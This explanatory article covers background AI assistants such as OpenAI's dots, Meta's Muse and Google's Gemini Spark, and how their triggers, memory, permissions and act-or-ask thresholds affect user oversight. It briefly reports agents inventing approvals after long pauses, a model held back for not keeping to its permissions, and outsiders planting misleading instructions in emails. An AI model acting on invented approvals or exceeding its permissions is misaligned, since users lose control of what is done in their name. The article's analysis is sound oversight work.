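# Background AI assistants that act without being prompted, and what they do to human awareness and oversight of work

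## What is a background assistant, and what is new about it?

A background assistant is an AI agent that can start work without a new request from its user and keeps working when the user is away. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a calendar, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The older kind of product, the prompted assistant, works only in reply to a user's message. Google, Meta and OpenAI released background assistants to the public in 2026.

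Suppose a freelance writer has to bill a publication for an article. With a prompted assistant, she remembers the invoice, opens a chat window, types in the fee and gets a draft back. A background assistant can prepare the invoice even if she has forgotten it. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* recounts a similar case, which OpenAI offered when it launched its background assistants, called dots. A tester's dot found that the tester had not billed a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often dots get such tasks right. The invoice might be identical with either kind of assistant, but with a background assistant the writer first learns of the problem from the assistant and has to judge work she didn't ask for.

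A trigger is whatever starts a stretch of work. It can be a clock, an outside event such as an email, or the agent's own earlier decision. A run is one such stretch, from the trigger to the point where the agent saves its notes and stops.

### Starting, approving and watching

Vendors call these products "proactive" or "always-on". Neither term distinguishes three things that a user needs to keep apart: who starts a task, who approves the actions in it, and whether anyone watches while it runs. Researchers face the same ambiguity. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object that people apply "proactive" both to simple reminders and to systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. They add that the standard usability questionnaires were validated only on systems that wait for the user, and so do not cover timing and consent to unrequested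 actions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) used the word in another sense. That agent chose "proactively" among its tools, but each job began with a user's request, such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients.

A scheduled task falls between the two kinds of start. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini Spark* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells Spark, Google's background assistant, to check an inbox every Monday at 9 am, summarise the previous week's key emails and draw up a to-do list. The user chose the task once, and the schedule starts each run. With the forgotten invoice, the dot picked both the task and the moment, which is the stronger sense in which an assistant can start work.

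Approval can come from the user at the time, from a rule the user set earlier, or from another program. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that users can sort a dot's actions into those it may take on its own, those that need approval and those it may not take. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a background assistant, Muse, that can send something to the internet only if a second agent, the Sentinel, approves it. The Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. But the user's permission does not bind anyone else. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent, as Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, while Meta disputed Amazon's security concerns.

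Vendors let users watch these assistants work but don't require it. A user can open a dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, according to Engadget. Meta promises a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. Reading that record the next morning differs from watching because the work is finished and the user can no longer redirect it.

A product can be high on one of these and low on another. Devin, an AI software engineer, works on a job for long periods, but its user can see every step, go back to an earlier point and correct Devin. ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, starts by itself while the user sleeps, but it produces summaries, so there is little to approve. A dot with no assigned task also starts by itself, but OpenAI then limits it to what the company calls proactive research, in which it can read the user's connected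 apps but cannot send messages, change content or control a browser.

### From the Office Assistant to dots

Software that offers unrequested help is about thirty years old. Microsoft put an animated Office Assistant, usually a paper clip, into Office 97. It tracked what people typed and offered advice, for example when a document began like a letter. Many users disliked the interruptions. Microsoft turned the feature off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. During the same period, researchers worked on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine can take the next step. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published principles for these systems, including a rule for weighing the expected benefit of an action against the disruption to the user. These early systems could recognise only a few situations and offer only a few kinds of help.

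Chase (2024), in *UX for Agents, Part 2*, used the term "ambient agents" for agents that work in the background. Harrison Chase runs LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. He argued that people tolerate slow work better when they are not sitting in front of it, which gives an agent time to be more careful. Several agents can also work at once, while a person using a chat window is usually limited to one task. He proposed moving the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop", meaning that users can see the intermediate steps, pause the work, correct it and let it continue. The agent could still ask for help. His own email assistant sent him questions through the messaging service Slack, such as whether he wanted to attend a conference. Chase had called this arrangement an "Agent Inbox", but found it "a bit of a chilling thought"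 that it was really an inbox for humans to assist agents.

Pulse brought a limited version to paying ChatGPT users a year later. Each night it used each user's chats, and their email and calendar if connected, to prepare five to ten summaries for the morning, as Jacobs describes in *OpenAI rolls out Pulse, personalized reports from ChatGPT*. Fidji Simo, then in charge of applications at OpenAI, presented it as a first step in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She wrote that most agents "still need to be told what to do", and compared the intended product to the human assistants of wealthy people, who anticipate what their employers need.

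Products that could also act soon followed. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, spread in early 2026 among people willing to run it on their own computers. In April, OpenAI released workspace agents for organisations. Google announced Gemini Spark at its developer conference in May and opened it to American subscribers of its most expensive plan by the end of the month. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* describes an opt-in service that can, for instance, check credit card bills for hidden fees every month. In July, Google extended Spark to its cheaper Pro plan in the United States and to top-tier subscribers in most other countries. Sharma (2026) notes in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* that the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria remained excluded.

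Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Muse remembers details a person mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted. For example, it can turn a saved recipe video into a grocery list.

OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September, at first for subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that one day earlier an OpenAI safety executive had said the company would hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standard for keeping to its assigned tasks and permissions. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. After a small test in November, OpenAI opened dots on 2 December to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and to users in the European countries that had been waiting for regulatory approval. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports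 that companies on the Enterprise plan can try them at no extra cost until 13 January, when OpenAI will turn them on by default. Rival products include xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* adds Microsoft's Autopilot.

It is hard to establish how many people use these assistants. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated more than 902,000 downloads of Muse in its first six days and more than 3.4 million by 25 September, according to TelecomTalk's *Meta Muse AI App Surges in Popularity*. A download does not show that the person connected an email account or that the assistant started work by itself. The available numbers for dots are even weaker. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* repeats OpenAI's totals of 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, but these cover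 ChatGPT as a whole, so they indicate the size of the possible audience, not how many people have created a dot.

### Ideas from the study of automated machines

Engineers and psychologists studied people who oversee machines long before language models existed, and their vocabulary fits the new products fairly well. The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person sets goals, watches a machine act and steps in when needed. He divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. People who use background assistants still do most of this. They teach the assistant by connecting apps and writing rules, monitor it through a list of its activities, and intervene by stopping a task. However, the assistant takes over some of the planning.

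To do the rest she needs what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, in a paper of 1995, called situation awareness. Endsley distinguished three levels:

- Perception: the person takes in the relevant facts. The freelance writer knows that the article has appeared and that no invoice has gone out.
- Comprehension: the person understands what the facts mean for her goals. The writer realises that the publication pays thirty days after it receives an invoice, so the money will be late.
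- Projection: the person anticipates what will happen next. The writer sees that she will be short when the rent falls due and that she should write to the editor today.

Each level depends on the one before. A request to approve an invoice for a stated sum gives the writer one fact, and she can approve the invoice without reaching the other two levels. She also can't learn from the request whether the editor agreed to a different fee in a later email, unless the assistant has found that email and mentions it.

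Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a way to describe how much of a task a machine does. Their 2000 paper divides any task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree.

| Stage | What it involves | In the case of the forgotten invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting and sorting data | Reading the writer's email and files |
| Information analysis | Drawing inferences from the data | Finding an article with no matching invoice |
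| Decision selection | Choosing among possible actions | Settling on an invoice, its amount and its recipient |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | Sending the invoice |

For decisions and actions, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the machine offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts without asking. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

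The tester's invoice was a level 5 case, although the dot had done the reading and analysis on its own. An action the user has cleared the dot to take on its own is at level 7 or above, depending on how the product reports it. A software update can change these levels. OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that its dots have become less likely to ask for permission a user has already given, but still check before important actions. This should save users some pointless questions, but it also relies more on the dot's interpretation of what the user agreed to.

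### The difference from an autopilot

Much of the older research concerns aircraft, and an autopilot is the usual example of supervisory control. The crew switches it on, sets a heading and an altitude, and sits in front of instruments that display both. Pilots may still monitor it badly, and experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem give good reason to expect that. The problem is that people respond more slowly and less well when they have to take over work a machine had been doing. Even so, the crew knows that a machine is flying the aircraft and what it is supposed to do.

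A background assistant can remove that knowledge, because it chooses the task as well as doing it. The scale of Parasuraman and his co-authors doesn't cover this, because it grades how a person and a machine share a task that somebody has already defined. The writer with the forgotten invoice did not know there was a task, and so had no reason to supervise how it was handled. Ortiz, a reporter who describes herself as a sceptic about agents, set up a dot and, without further input, began to receive notifications of things it had spotted. She found them impressive, but she learned what the dot had been working on only when it notified her.

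Aviation offers a partial precedent. Software called MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it before the first of two fatal crashes, in 2018. Those crews, too, were supervising a machine without knowing it. A manual could have described MCAS, because Boeing's engineers had fixed the one thing it would do and the conditions in which it would do it, but no manual can list in advance what an assistant will do with access to a person's email, files and several thousand apps.

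How much this matters depends on what the assistant is allowed to do before anyone knows about it. The read-only limit on a dot's proactive research is a real safeguard because it stops the dot from emailing a client while it looks for work on its own initiative. *Google introduces personalised round-the-clock AI assistant Gemini Spark* (Aryan, 2026) reports a similar promise from a director of Google's Gemini app, who said that Spark cannot send an email or delete anything without asking. If these controls work as the companies describe, the user should see most unrequested work with outside consequences as a proposal before it takes effect.

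They do much less about items that an assistant reads and dismisses. Suppose the writer's assistant goes through her inbox, flags the forgotten invoice and treats a letter about overdue tax as unimportant. It has taken no action on the letter, so it has nothing to ask her to approve. The activity view that OpenAI added in December shows what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A letter that the assistant dismissed may not appear under any of these. Unless she still reads her mail herself, she can't tell whether nothing needed her attention or the assistant missed something.

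## How does an assistant start work without a prompt?

A background assistant is inactive for most of the day. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to build such products, explains that "always-on" describes only how the agent seems to its user. An event, such as an email, starts a run, in which the language model reads the event, then calls tools and reads the results until it has finished the task. The agent then saves information about what happened and stays inactive until the next event. Each run takes place in a session, Anthropic's word for the transcript of messages and tool calls.

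A background assistant uses the same loop as a prompted agent, but it has extra software around the model that controls when the model runs, what carries over between runs and how its work reaches the user.

Agents cost less to run if they sleep when they have no work. *Long-running agents*, documentation from the hosting company Cloudflare, gives the example of 10,000 agents that each work 1% of the time. If they sleep the rest of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment. Anthropic says the newest models also cost less to run on long tasks. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40% less on typical work. Anthropic also says recent models are better at judging what users want and when to check in with them. Both companies sell the services they describe, and Anthropic's figure measures cost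 rather than judgement.

The sleep cycle also means that a dot "keeping an eye on" something, as OpenAI puts it, can check it only during runs. Between runs, no model is reading the user's email. Conventional software waits for a set time or for certain kinds of event, and the assistant does nothing until one of them occurs.

### The five parts around the model

Anthropic lists five parts of an unprompted assistant: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. With a prompted assistant, the user handles much of this herself by deciding when to start, remembering what happened last time and reading the answer as it appears.

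An assistant can start work from an event inbox, which is a queue of things that have happened. The simplest version has a database table of events, a handler that adds new ones, and a background program, called the worker, that picks them up. Anthropic warns that if each source of events calls the agent directly instead, two events arriving together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event altogether. For instance, if two emails about the same contract arrived in the same minute, two runs might put two different dates in the calendar. A lost event is harder to notice, because to the user it looks as if nothing happened.

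A timer starts the agent at a set time. Cloudflare distinguishes timers held in a program's working memory, which are lost when the program shuts down, from schedules saved in a database, which survive. A crash or software update can shut an agent down at any point, so it should save a reminder for six weeks' time in the database. Without timers, an agent could respond only to events and would have no occasion to notice that something hadn't happened, such as a client's payment.

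**Memory.** A model starts each session with no information about earlier ones unless the software supplies it. Anthropic's hosting service for agents works this way by default, according to @IT's *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026). Developers can add a memory feature that stores a user's settings, a project's conventions and past mistakes in text files.

Giving the model the whole history each time does not solve the problem. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork and deliveries. As the history grows, each step costs more and the model starts to lose track of which step it has reached. After a pause of several days, it may also invent approvals. These matter most for oversight, because an agent that treats permission as already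 given is unlikely to ask for it. Saboo and Dong recommend keeping an explicit record of completed steps, separate from the conversation. They work for Google and are promoting its software for building agents, and they do not report how often these failures happen.

The memory can also change between tasks. @IT describes a feature called "dreaming", which Anthropic was offering as a research preview in June 2026. It runs on a schedule, looking for patterns in an agent's past sessions and reorganising the stored memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or have a person review them first.

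**Permission settings** determine which accounts an agent can reach and which actions need the user's consent. Without them, an agent with access to an email account could do anything there that its owner could. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* explains that Anthropic's hosting service also keeps login credentials outside the environment where the agent runs the code it writes, so that code cannot read them. Cloudflare expects people to take hours or days to approve an action, so the agent has to pause and later resume from its saved record. Saboo and Dong describe invented approvals after this kind of pause.

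The **outbox** carries results and questions back to the user. A dot can post a message in ChatGPT, and since late October some American subscribers have been able to receive its updates as text messages. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that a dot can text only its own user. Without an outbox, an assistant could finish a task correctly and leave the result in a file that nobody opens. Even with a working outbox, the user may not hear about a run, because she receives only what the assistant puts in it.

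### Three kinds of trigger

Users can best predict what an assistant will do when it runs on a fixed schedule. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers routines, which combine an instruction, a code repository and a trigger. One example from AI Central is a routine that updates a project's software components every night. Routines run on Anthropic's servers, so they keep working after the developer closes her laptop. She knows when a routine will run and what it has been told to do, but she can't be sure what steps it will take, because it tries another approach when it meets an unexpected error. An ordinary scheduled program would usually stop.

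When an outside event starts a run, the user knows in advance what kind of event it will be but not when it will happen. Routines can also start from a webhook, an automatic message that one web service sends to another when something happens. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can respond to events in Gmail, Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub, and that a dot can check for such events across a user's connected apps. Event triggers give outsiders some influence over the assistant. Anyone who knows the user's email address may be able to start a run and give the model text, including text meant to mislead it. OpenAI promises to pause or stop a dot when its systems detect malicious instructions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*.

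The user knows least when the agent sets its own task. In an example from OpenAI, a dot notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and it checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request once the user approves. Even an agent that sets its own tasks can't start itself, because no model is running while it is idle. Either a clock or an outside event starts it and it then finds something to do, or an earlier run has saved a timer for a later one.

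OpenClaw, the open-source agent that spread in early 2026, combines a fixed schedule with an open-ended task. Its "heartbeat" starts the agent at regular intervals, every half hour by default, and has it read a short checklist and consider whether anything needs attention. If the model finds nothing to report, it replies with a standard acknowledgement, which the software normally discards. The user then receives no message, and can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the agent missed something.

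In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a "persistent mode" for Codex, its programming agent. The mode had not been released, so the test is evidence of the company's interest in agents that keep working between requests, but not of how people use them.

### How a model learns to propose a task

Once awake, the agent has to work out whether there is anything worth doing, and it has no instruction to go by. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, treated this as a problem of prediction. At each moment *t* the model receives a new event (E), the user's recent activity (A) and the state of the computer (S), such as its files and open web pages. It then produces a prediction (P), which is either a proposed task or nothing:

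Pₜ = f(Eₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ)

Here *f* is the model, and R is the user's verdict. R is 1 if the model proposes a task and the user accepts it, or if the model proposes nothing and the user needs no help. Otherwise, R is 0. The aim is to maximize the expected value of R, so proposing nothing when the user needs no help counts as much as proposing a task the user accepts.

The researchers recorded real computer use in programming, writing and daily life, including keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents and browsing. A language model turned the recordings into plain descriptions, for example that the user had opened a new browser tab and gone to Google. To get enough training material, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate similar situations with a simulated user. This produced 6,790 training events in 136 scenarios. They kept 233 real events for the final test.

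The training signal came from people's decisions to accept or reject proposals. Nine language models suggested tasks for each event, and the researchers selected five of the suggestions. Three annotators, all computer science students, could accept or reject each one, or reject all five if they thought the user needed no help, and the majority decided. The team then trained a separate reward model on these judgements to predict whether a person would accept a proposal. Its predictions closely matched the annotators' judgements on 120 unseen examples, with a score of 91.8% on the F1 measure explained below. GPT-4o did worse, accepting every proposal in the cases where the annotators had found that the user needed no help.

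The researchers then trained two small open models on the simulated events and compared them with other models on the 233 real events. In the results below, recall is roughly the share of the user's needs that the model caught. Precision is the share of the model's proposals that the reward model accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share it rejected. F1 combines recall and precision in one score.

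| Model | Recall | Precision | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.47% | 37.31% | 62.69% | 31.65% |
| GPT-4o | 98.11% | 48.15% | 51.85% | 64.60% |
| Qwen2-7B before training | 98.02% | 44.00% | 56.00% | 60.74% |
| Qwen2-7B after training | 100.00% | 49.78% | 50.22% | 66.47% |

The trained version of Qwen2-7B had the best F1 score, but half of its proposals were unwanted. Its perfect recall is less impressive because a model that offers help at nearly every opportunity will rarely miss a need. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models kept offering unnecessary help even when told to offer only what was essential. In one case, the user had only double-clicked the icon of a programming editor, and GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide.

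The team tried two ways to reduce false alarms, and both had drawbacks. When GPT-4o could offer up to three tasks at once, its false-alarm rate fell from 51.85% to 36.44%. But the test counted the set as a success if any one of the tasks was acceptable, and a real user would have had to read all three. In the other experiment, GPT-4o received the reward model's feedback on a draft before making its final proposal. False alarms fell to 44.74%, but recall dropped from 98.11% to 56.76% because the models tended to propose nothing after criticism, even when the user needed help.

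In the final test, a reward model stood in for a live user. It was trained on the opinions of computer science students, who had judged descriptions of computer activity rather than interruptions to their own work. Acceptance is also a limited target, since a user may accept an offer to schedule a meeting and still end up with the wrong date. All the models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how often today's dots or Muse propose something useless. The companies' examples don't show this either. A story about a forgotten invoice describes one successful proposal, but calculating a false-alarm rate requires data on unsuccessful proposals, and calculating recall requires data on the occasions when the assistant should have spoken and did not.

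### What dots, Muse and Gemini Spark may do unasked

OpenAI separates looking for work from acting on what the dot finds. During proactive research, a dot can save private notes but otherwise has only the read-only access described earlier. Neither the dot nor the user's settings can lift these limits, Search Engine Journal reports.

Different controls apply if the research leads to an action. A dot has built-in rules about when to act independently and when to ask, and the user can adjust them with Custom Rules, the allow, ask or block settings mentioned earlier. A user who has allowed a kind of action in advance may therefore not be asked when the dot takes it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

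The rules can overlap when an assistant buys something. OpenAI requires approval for every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, its payment service. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website, and recommends one spending rule for all payment methods. It also suggests telling the dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. A person who mentions having $100 for a coffee maker may only want to know what is available.

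Research is read-only in that it cannot change anything in the user's apps, but the dot still writes to its own memory, and later runs can rely on what it wrote. When dots launched, users could not view or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not delete what the dot had already saved from it. Resetting the dot deleted its memories, along with its conversations and scheduled tasks. Permissions for connected apps are shared across dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so a dot may be able to use a connection that someone made months ago for a single chat.

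The research limit on dots depends on how the work began, whereas the published controls on Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark depend on what the assistant is about to do. The Sentinel approves what Muse sends out and monitors its behaviour. Users choose which apps Muse can access and with what permissions, and Muse can ask them when a task needs a decision. Google says Spark asks for confirmation before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. Shivam describes no separate read-only mode for unrequested work in either product.

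Spark and dots still differ on actions that fall between harmless reading and obviously serious steps. Shivam notes that Spark can copy details from a user's email into a spreadsheet and keep calendars or documents up to date under standing instructions. Changing a calendar entry spends no money and sends no email, so it may not count as high-stakes, although a wrong date can be expensive. A dot couldn't make that change with its research tools and would have to pass it through the action rules, which might require it to ask the user first.

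Muse and Spark also keep information for later use. Muse can apply a detail from one conversation to a task in another. Google is replacing its Gems, customised versions of Gemini that a user selects, with Skills, reusable instructions that Gemini can apply when it judges them relevant. A user who wrote every instruction may still not know which ones Gemini applied in a particular run. Users can open and correct a spreadsheet that Spark maintains, but they cannot correct a private note that they are unable to view.

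### One email, from arrival to sleep

Suppose the freelance writer from the previous section also has a yearly contract for a monthly column. It renews automatically on 31 March unless she or the publication gives 30 days' notice, so she has until 1 March to cancel or ask for a higher fee. On 12 January the editor emails to say the renewal date has moved to 28 February, which makes 29 January her last day to give notice. Her assistant has the five parts that Anthropic lists and the permissions that dots had at launch.

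| What happens | Can the writer learn of it? |
|---|---|
| The email arrives at 2.10 am, and the inbox records an event. | Yes, if she reads the email herself. The assistant has told her nothing yet. |
| A run starts. The software loads the assistant's notes, which give the date as 31 March. | Only if she happens to look at the dot's list of work in progress. |
| The model reads the email and the contract, and concludes that the date has changed. | Probably not. It reads through her connected apps, so its cloud computer may have nothing to show her. |
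| The assistant saves the new date in a private note. | No. She cannot view individual memories. |
| The model settles whether the change is worth mentioning. | No. If it chooses silence, she gets no message. |
| The outbox sends her a message that offers to correct her calendar. | Yes. This is the first time the assistant brings the matter to her. |
| The calendar entry changes, after the rules and the separate check. | Yes, if the dot asks first. If a Custom Rule already allows it, she may find out only from the calendar or the list of completed work. |
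| The assistant sets a timer for 22 January, to see whether she has replied to the editor, and goes to sleep. | Perhaps, if the timer appears among the dot's scheduled activities. |

The dot's activity lists, which include scheduled work according to TechRadar, could help the writer at several points in the run, but she is unlikely to open them at ten past two in the morning. A message reaches her without any effort on her part, but by the time it arrives, the assistant has already interpreted the email, saved its interpretation and judged the news important enough to pass on.

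The content of the message matters too. "Your renewal date has moved to 28 February" is accurate, but it leaves her to work out that the deadline for notice has moved from 1 March to 29 January. "You have until 29 January to renegotiate" gives her that deadline directly. A log of messages sent would count either one as a successful notification. She might also approve the calendar change without noticing that it includes only the renewal date, not the notice deadline.

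An error earlier in the run can prevent the message from being sent. For example, the model might take the email to be about a different contract and leave 31 March in its notes. The run then ends normally, and the list of completed work may show that the dot checked her email. No permission rule applies, because the assistant has not tried to change anything. When she asks in the last week of January how long she has to renegotiate, the assistant may consult its notes and answer that she has until 1 March.

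## When should it act, ask or stay silent?

When the freelance writer's assistant read the editor's email at 2.10 am, it could correct her calendar, ask her first or say nothing. Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for such choices in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and illustrated it with LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email software. Each time a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it filled in a calendar entry, asked whether she wanted one, or waited. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

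### Horvitz's rule

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To apply it, the software needs the probability *p* that the user wants the task done, and the value of each option if she does and if she doesn't.

Suppose a client is late in paying the writer, and her assistant has drafted a reminder. The values below are invented.

| Option | She wants it sent | She doesn't want it sent |
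|---|---|---|
| Send the reminder | 10 | −40 |
| Ask her first | 7 | −3 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

An unwanted reminder is expensive because she may have privately given the client more time. Asking is worth a little less than sending when she wants the reminder, since she has to stop and answer, and a pointless question costs her a small interruption. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives:

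- Send: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40
- Ask: 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 3
- Stay silent: 0

Asking is better than staying silent when 10*p* − 3 is above 0, which means *p* is above 0.30. Sending the reminder without asking is better than asking when 50*p* − 40 is above 10*p* − 3, which means *p* is above 0.925. The assistant should therefore stay silent when *p* is below 0.30, ask when it is between 0.30 and 0.925, and send the reminder without asking when it is above 0.925. At a probability of 0.60, for example, the expected value is 3 for asking and −10 for sending.

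One formula gives all of these thresholds. If the bolder of two options loses L more points when the user doesn't want the task and gains G more when she does, it is the better choice when *p* is greater than L / (L + G). Sending rather than asking risks 37 extra points to gain 3, so the threshold is 37/40, or 0.925. If the assistant could not ask, it would compare sending with silence, and the threshold would be 40/50, or 0.80. An assistant that can ask should therefore act less often than one that can't.

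### What moves the thresholds

| Change to the example | Silence is best below | Acting is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| An unwanted reminder costs 90 points, not 40 | 0.30 | 0.967 |
| An unwanted action costs only 5 points | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| She is busy, and any question costs her 3 more points | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| She is very busy, and any question costs her 5 more points | 0.80 | 0.80 |
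| She is in a hurry, and silence costs 5 points if she wanted help | 0.20 | 0.925 |

An assistant should be more confident before acting when a mistake would do more harm, but the confidence it needs before asking stays the same. When a mistake would do little harm, as with a draft the user can delete, the assistant has little reason to ask.

In the rows for the busy user, the assistant asks fewer questions but also needs less certainty before acting without permission. When the penalty for a question rises by five points, asking is never the best option. Horvitz argued instead that a user's concentration on other work should raise the threshold for acting. The results differ because LookOut acted by opening a calendar on the user's screen, which interrupted her as a question would. A background assistant can send an email without her noticing, so only its questions interrupt her. A developer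 who tells such an assistant to respect the user's concentration may therefore get one that acts without permission more readily while she concentrates.

LookOut let users set either the values or just the two thresholds. Most people couldn't say whether their threshold for an unpaid invoice is 0.85 or 0.925, but they can say that an assistant must never email a client unasked, which amounts to a threshold of 1.

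### When the estimates are wrong

The rule works well only if the numbers in it are accurate. Suppose the assistant puts *p* at 0.95 for a group of reminders, but the writer wants only 80% of them sent. The assistant sends them all, and the expected value of sending is zero because the harm from the unwanted 20% cancels the benefit of the rest, whereas asking would have been worth 5 points per reminder.

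Misjudging the penalties does similar harm. An assistant that scores an unwanted reminder at −10 when the true value is −40 will send one whenever *p* is above 0.70. At 0.75, it loses an average of 2.5 points per reminder, while asking a question would have gained 4.5. An assistant that underestimates *p*, or overestimates the penalty for asking a question, will stay silent about things the user wanted to know.

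Users are more likely to notice when an assistant acts wrongly than when it wrongly stays silent. A reminder that should not have gone out annoys the client and probably leads to a complaint to the vendor. If the assistant never proposes a reminder that was needed, nobody complains, and the writer may blame the client for the late payment. A company that adjusts its assistant in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too quiet. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o similarly became too quiet after its drafts were criticized, and missed many more of the users' needs.

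About half of the proposals from even the best model in those experiments were unwanted, so it was far from fit to act alone. With *p* at 0.5, asking has a value of 2 in the example, and acting has a value of −15.

Even a correct *p* is only the probability that the user wants the task done. She may want the reminder but get one with the wrong sum. If the assistant is 95% sure that she wants it and 95% sure that the draft is right, and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is about 90%. If a wrong sum does as much damage as an unwanted email, 90% is below the threshold for acting, although each estimate alone is above it. Asking her first prevents the mistake only if she reads the draft closely enough to find it.

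### What an interruption costs

The figure of 3 points for a pointless question was invented, but researchers have tried to measure how much interruptions disrupt work. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which people worked through a seven-step task on a computer. After an interruption of only five seconds, they took longer than usual over the next step.

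Findings on longer tasks are more complicated. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or sent instant messages about every two minutes with questions that participants had to answer at once. The questions were either about human resources or about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

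| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, without the interruptions | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |

People finished the emails faster when they were repeatedly interrupted, and made no more mistakes, but their replies were somewhat shorter. Mark and colleagues think participants sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and became more stressed as a result. The times exclude the minutes spent on the supervisor's questions, so they don't show that interruptions save time overall. The task was also a series of short, separate emails, where it is easy to find one's place again. A writer halfway through a difficult paragraph may not be able to compensate in the same way, and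 the experiment doesn't show whether people could keep up the pace for a whole day.

For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz logged what 27 Microsoft employees did on their computers during two weeks of real work. Email alerts interrupted the employees about four times an hour, and in 41% of cases they switched to their email within 15 seconds. The average diversion lasted nine and a half minutes for email and eight minutes for instant messages, because people who had opened their inbox went on to do other things there. After responding immediately to an email, they took another 16 and a half minutes on average to get back to where they had been in the original task, compared with 11 minutes for instant messages.

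Much of the combined 26 minutes went on other work, some of it useful, so the total doesn't measure time lost to an email alert. Without a comparison group, Iqbal and Horvitz also could not tell how soon the same people would have left their task anyway. The average of 16 and a half minutes had a standard deviation of over 27 minutes, so a few very long absences probably pulled it up. People returned sooner when the window with their original task was still mostly visible.

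A better-known figure, 23 minutes, measures how long people stayed away from an interrupted task, not how long they needed to concentrate again once they were back. The psychologist Gloria Mark gave it in a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, about a study in which her team followed office workers around. She reported that people resumed 82% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and that they had usually worked on about two other tasks in the meantime. UC Irvine's notice of a *Forbes* article instead says she found that people need over 23 minutes to regain full focus after an interruption. Neither her 2008 experiment nor the results of the Microsoft study include that number.

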